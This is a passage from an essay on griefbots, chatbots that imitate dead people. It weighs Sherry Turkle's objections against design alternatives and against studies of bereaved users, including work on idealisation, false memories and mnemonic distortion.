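Her rule leaves room for software that deals with a dead person without impersonating them. Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind and Jed Brubaker of the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describe this option in *Generative Ghosts*. They define a generative ghost as an AI agent that represents a dead person and can produce new material instead of only repeating what the person left. One choice its designers face is whether it should speak as the dead person, which Morris and Brubaker call reincarnation, or about them, which they call representation.

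The Harriet chatbot was a reincarnation. If asked why Harriet left her husband, a representation built from the same memoir might have replied that Turkle later heard an account from her father, and then given that account. That answer would be duller, but it would make clear whose account it is.

This design doesn't falsely speak as "I" for the dead person. It also answers most of the objection about standing, because a guide to someone's papers doesn't need to have been ill or bereaved. It fits the narrower version of Turkle's claim about mourning, in which the problem is inventing new words for the dead person. A daughter who learns from a representation what her mother wrote about marriage still has to imagine what her mother would have said about the daughter's own marriage.

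Using the third person does nothing about the missing stake. If the program expresses sympathy in its own character, it is again offering pretend empathy, now as a kind of archivist, and again using the "I" that Turkle objects to in any chatbot. A representation can also make things up. An invented memory may be harder to catch in the third person, because the mourner can no longer notice that it doesn't sound like her mother.

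It is unclear whether anyone would want a chatbot that summarizes a memoir. Turkle wrote the memoir herself, so a summary of it probably wouldn't keep her at the screen. That would appeal to someone worried about the hold griefbots have on people, but a company that charges by the month has a reason to build chatbots that people keep using.

### Griefbots as make-believe

In a 2025 essay for the magazine Aeon, the cartoonist Amy Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Story defend the use of the first person by chatbots of the dead, arguing that people can approach these chatbots imaginatively, much as they approach art or theatre. Amy Kurzweil's grandfather Fred, a musician who fled Vienna in 1938, died before she was born. Her father, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, kept Fred's papers and used them for a chatbot that answered questions with sentences Fred had written.

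Kurzweil and Story directly address the charge of deception. When the ghost in *Hamlet* says "I am thy father's spirit", the actor isn't lying to the audience. Turkle once took a similar view of ELIZA, because she thought its users were talking to it "as if" it were a person. She now uses "as-if" as a criticism, so she disagrees with Kurzweil and Story about whether users can keep up the pretence without coming to believe it.

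Some users forget that they are talking to a machine. Gleick quotes the evolutionary theorist Richard Dawkins, who named his chatbot Claudia and wrote of talking to such programs, "I totally forget that they are machines." Dawkins is an imperfect example because he had come to think that Claudia might be conscious, so he wasn't pretending. Turkle never forgot that she was talking to a chatbot. Her inability to look away could even support Kurzweil and Story's view, since a good play has the same effect on people who know that the actors are acting.

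Unlike a play, however, a chatbot has no set ending, so Turkle's complaint that the séance "never has to end" still holds unless designers build one in. Fred's chatbot is also a favourable case for the theatrical defence. A man with a body and a history had written its sentences, so the "I" in them was his, even if the program chose which sentence answered which question, whereas the Harriet chatbot wrote its own lines. Amy Kurzweil had also never met her grandfather, so she was getting to know him and had no daily habit of talking to him to give up. The theatrical defence works well for descendants like her, but it is much less secure for someone recently widowed.

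It also leaves open the question of who cares what happens to the mourner. Audiences don't mind that actors don't care about them personally, because actors don't offer to look after them. A griefbot that says it will always be there does make that offer, and sooner or later a user will rely on it when she is considering suicide to join the person it imitates. Changing the pronoun or presenting the conversation as theater won't help her then. The designer can have the program drop the role and put her in touch with a human being, but that would concede Turkle's point about who is able to care.

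## What studies of bereaved users show about mourning and memory

Turkle's argument leads to two predictions that researchers could test. The first, which Turkle makes herself, is that people who use griefbots will fail to let go of the dead. Flora Davis, writing for Silver Century, quotes her definition of grieving as "the very difficult process of accepting a loss". By that definition, a user who had failed to grieve would still be living as though the loss had not happened.

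The second prediction is that the griefbot will displace the user's memory of the dead person. Turkle doesn't say this in the remarks quoted so far; it is inferred from her view that mourners build an inner figure of the dead. If a machine supplies the dead person's words for long enough, that figure may come to resemble the machine's version.

### Ten mourners and the claim about sociability

In an early study, *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues held interviews of about an hour with ten people who had used chatbots while grieving. They recruited participants through Facebook and Reddit, including forums for fans of particular chatbots. Nine of the ten were men, and eight were American. Their chatbots were older and cruder than today's, and one man complained that his forgot the subject within two sentences.

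The researchers classified only five of the ten participants as griefbot users. Three of these talked to a simulated father, one to a fiancée and one to a half-sister. The other five had used Replika as a friend or a romantic partner.

The griefbot users were mostly positive. A woman who had lost her father two months earlier talked to his simulation late at night, when she was alone and didn't want to repeat herself to her family. A man who had never been close to his father had the "what if" conversations they had missed, and found them "strangely therapeutic". Another said he used the bot to refresh his memory of his fiancée, "so that I could connect with the memory", rather than to connect with the bot itself. This is close to what Turkle wants mourners to do, though she thinks griefbots will stop them from doing it. His account is a self-report, and nobody tested his memory.

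Xygkou and colleagues, who had worried that users would withdraw from other people, wrote that the mourners seemed "more capable of conducting normal socializing activities" because they had somewhere safe to confide. This became the study's best-known result. In Scientific American's podcast *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process*, the presenter said research seemed to suggest that recently bereaved people who used griefbots were more likely to be social.

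The interviews don't support the claim that griefbots make mourners more sociable. The clearest case is a widower who started going to his parents' house for coffee and later went back to restaurants, but the chatbot he credited was a Replika girlfriend, not a griefbot of his wife. Another Replika user was skipping the weekly board games he used to attend without fail. The researchers also asked people directly whether the chatbot had made them more socially active, and had no record of how sociable they had been before. Many of the ten interviewees did say they still valued their friends and families, which is weak evidence against the fear that griefbots isolate people.

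Recruiting in chatbot forums also skews the sample. People hurt by a griefbot probably leave the forums, as do people who no longer need one, so the study could have missed the best evidence for and against Turkle's view. Also, two of the five griefbot users had used theirs for only three or four weeks, and for ten hours at most.

### Two short conversations in Boulder

For *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026), Manning, Sullivan and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder observed sixteen volunteers aged 22 to 50 using griefbots. Each volunteer described a dead relative or friend, then had two text conversations of about twenty minutes, one with a program that spoke as the dead person and one with a program that spoke about them. A researcher pasted the messages into ChatGPT, checked the replies and sent them back, so each reply took a minute or more. The team then interviewed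 the volunteers about how the two conversations compared.

According to Metzger's *Artificial resurrection* (2026), the team had expected people to find the experience creepy, but most liked it and generally preferred the program that spoke as the dead person. One woman said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another, whose grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, thanked the simulation for keeping the promise and asked it to come again. The first reaction sounds like a goodbye and the second like the endless séance that Turkle fears, but after twenty minutes neither woman could know whether her own use would help her say goodbye or keep her coming back.

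Many of the volunteers shared Turkle's worry. One man said that if he used the griefbot for months, he might not like the person he became. A woman feared that her brother, who was still struggling with their loss, might get addicted to asking the simulation for an explanation. Most worried more about other people than about themselves. But they were guessing after less than an hour's use, so neither their fears nor their enthusiasm is good evidence of long-term effects.

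The volunteers were also not the mourners a griefbot would tempt most. Ten of the sixteen chose a grandparent, and nobody chose a spouse or a child. Only two had lost the person within the past year. A woman who saw her grandmother at holidays has fewer daily habits to give up than a widow does.

Manning and colleagues found that volunteers often ignored the difference between a program that speaks as a dead person and one that speaks about them. They called the program "grandma" or "grandpa" just after it had introduced itself as somebody speaking about their grandparent. Nobody made the opposite mistake. If this holds for longer use, having programs speak about the dead instead of as them will do less to keep people at a distance than supporters of the idea might hope.

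News coverage can make this research look larger than it is, because separate reports appear to rest on the same sixteen people. In July, Hulick (2026) reported in Science News, in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, on a small study in which emotional fit mattered more than accuracy. The Boulder team had published that as one of its main findings two months earlier, so this is almost certainly the same study. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026), a radio item with Jack Manning, called the results positive.

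### Three users in *Eternal You*

The documentary in which Turkle appears follows people who used simulations outside any study. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian, used Project December in 2020 to simulate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years before. Jason Fagone told his story in the San Francisco Chronicle the following year. Barbeau spent a night talking to the simulation, and it moved him deeply even though he knew it was a program. His case doesn't prove that griefbots stop people letting go, because he had already been grieving for eight years when he used one. It also can't show whether the griefbot then shortened or prolonged his grief, because nobody knows how he would have felt without it.

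Christi Angel, another Project December user, asked a simulation of a man she had loved where he was, and it replied that he was in hell. Silver Century, which describes the case without naming her, reports that she was shocked and upset. Her distress came from a program making up a frightening statement about someone she loved and presenting it as his own words, and had little to do with failing to let go.

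Jang Ji-sung met a virtual version of her daughter. Davis describes what appears to be the same meeting, in which the mother repeatedly reached for the child, closed her arms on empty air, and sobbed. Viewers were indignant, but Jang later said the meeting had helped her. If she is right, people who judged the experiment by her tears were wrong, and judging another user's experience by her smiles could be just as misleading.

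These cases show that comfort and harm are both possible, but not how common either is, because film-makers look for people with striking stories.

### How users' memories changed

The best evidence on the second prediction comes from *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai. Li and Lan interviewed 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for at least a month, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Half had used one for seven months or more, including two who had used one for two years. Twenty were women, and their ages ranged from 17 to 40. Most used Doubao, a general chatbot from ByteDance. Nearly all had simulated a relative or friend, and only one had simulated a partner.

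Most interviewees said the griefbot had brought them relief. One woman felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the simulation, she felt that her grandmother was forgiving her, although she knew it wasn't real. A man who showed his simulated grandfather new photographs of their village said it was like continuing the relationship, "as if the deceased were still alive". Turkle would probably call this holding on, while a defender of continuing bonds would ask how he was managing in the rest of his life. Li and Lan didn't measure grief, so their interviews can't settle the disagreement.

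They focus mainly on memory and describe three changes. First, talking to the griefbot strengthened some memories. One woman's memories of her grandmother were vague when she tried to recall them alone, but became stronger when she chatted with the griefbot. This is the opposite of displacement, provided the strengthened memories were accurate.

Second, users idealised the dead. One woman said she would gradually forget her father's stubborn and stern side because "I don't want my father to become like that". Yet she also corrected the griefbot from memory when it didn't sound like him, telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way."

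Mourners idealise the dead even without software. Li and Lan can't say how much the griefbots added to this, because they had no comparison group, such as mourners who only looked at photographs. Griefbots could plausibly add to it because users choose what to tell the program. Another woman left out anything that might shame the family. The program then builds its replies on the flattering material, and the user goes over it repeatedly. Other users explained away the program's mistakes. One man treated its memory lapses as a sign of his uncle's old age.

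Third, some users began to mix real memories with invented ones. The main example is the woman who couldn't tell where her simulated grandmother's story about the scarf came from.

Her case shows confusion, but it doesn't quite show displacement, because she still had doubts. If she had fully accepted the story, she might have told the interviewers about the windy day as a childhood memory, and they would have had no reason to question it. Interviews are therefore likely to miss the people in whom displacement has gone furthest. Li and Lan also describe the three changes as a sequence, with blurring as the later stage. But they don't report following anyone over time, so the sequence depends on what users could recall about how their memories had changed.

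### Ward on mnemonic distortion

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford University, calls this danger mnemonic distortion in "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion", published in Philosophy & Technology in November 2026. It happens when a griefbot misrepresents a dead person and the user absorbs the misrepresentation into memory. At worst, in the paper's words as quoted by SmarterArticles, the result is "replacing our memories of the person we hoped to remember".

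Ward explains this as what the paper calls boundary conflation. A griefbot's reply may repeat something the dead person wrote, extend a view they held, or be invented, and all three appear in the same voice on the same screen. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author you know well, in which someone has mixed invented passages with true ones, and believing the parts you can't check because the parts you can check are right.

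Bereaved users may put too much trust in what a simulation says, because people overestimate how accurate language models are, tend to trust a source that responds to them more than one that doesn't, and can think less clearly when grieving. Users who want only comfort can also be misled, since someone who asks a simulated father about today's news will come away with a belief about what he would have thought.

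Ward accepts that memory is unreliable even without griefbots, and that a brother's version of events can change how his sister remembers their mother. But the sister knows whose version it is and can argue with him. Ward also says the risk depends on how designers build the griefbot. For example, a program that marked which sentences came from real letters would let users tell them apart from the rest.

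This is close to the second prediction, but it seems to conflict with Turkle's comment to The Atlantic that people who hold on can't make the dead part of themselves. In Ward's account, users do take something in, but some of it is false. If both are right, it is probably because some users never form an inner figure of the dead person, while others form one partly from things the machine made up.

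Ward's paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often distortion happens. An experiment unrelated to grief gives some support to the mechanism. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a crime and then had them answer questions, five of them misleading. People questioned by a generative chatbot formed over three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered a survey. The number of false memories in the chatbot group was unchanged a week later.

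This study had comparison groups, which the griefbot studies lack, and the researchers could check people's answers against a video. But the researchers planted the errors, and the witnesses had seen a stranger's crime only once. A daughter has decades of memories of her mother, which ought to make her harder to mislead.

Volunteers in the Boulder conversations checked the program against the person they remembered, and they were quick to notice the wrong tone. One man's simulated stepfather greeted him in a way the real one never would have, and he couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman accepted "mija", a Spanish endearment her grandmother had used, but noticed that the other Spanish phrases were wrong.

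But the volunteers also asked about things they had forgotten or never known, and they had nothing to check those answers against. They generally cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. They would easily accept a reply about an unknown part of a grandmother's life if the tone was right, and language models are good at producing such replies.

Children who never met the dead person are least able to recognize a simulation's mistakes. In the 2023 interviews, a software engineer described letting his daughter talk on special days to a simulation of the grandfather she never met. She has no memories of him, so the simulation can supply her first ones. When it can't answer her questions, she asks her father, who explains. He can also correct mistakes she brings to him, but only because he knew her grandfather.

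### After the first three weeks

Turkle's warning against relying on the first three weeks, reported by Connect Speakers Bureau, was about chatbots in general. It applies especially to the Boulder study, where nobody used the griefbot for even an hour, and to the two people in the 2023 study who had used theirs for about a month. Their relief may be real, but it is little evidence of how they would feel after a year.

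The remark doesn't make her own forecast more likely. If three weeks is too short to show that griefbots are safe, it is also too short to show that they do harm, and any later effect could be good. Some people may just get bored. The Fudan users had all passed the three-week mark, some by nearly two years, and most still reported relief. That is mildly reassuring, but people who had stopped using a griefbot because it upset them would have been less likely to volunteer.

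In an unpublished study that Berreby described in Scientific American, the psychologist Mary-Frances O'Connor and other researchers had widowed people record how they felt from day to day. At first, they felt more grief than usual when they thought about their spouses, but after two years most of them felt less grief than usual when they did. If griefbots obstruct mourning, this change should come later for people who use them, or not at all. To find out, researchers would have to follow griefbot users and similar mourners who don't use them for two years.

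They would also need to include the people most likely to come to harm. O'Connor worries most about people in the first shock of loss. In one study, about a third of people at that stage felt that the dead person had contacted them. The grief therapist Robert Neimeyer, one of Xygkou's co-authors, thinks the people most likely to become addicted to a griefbot are the 7 to 10 percent of the bereaved who are constantly anxious about their relationships. It is hard to study either group without exposing them to the risk. The Boulder team asked volunteers about their emotional readiness before starting, which was sensible but would also tend to exclude such people.
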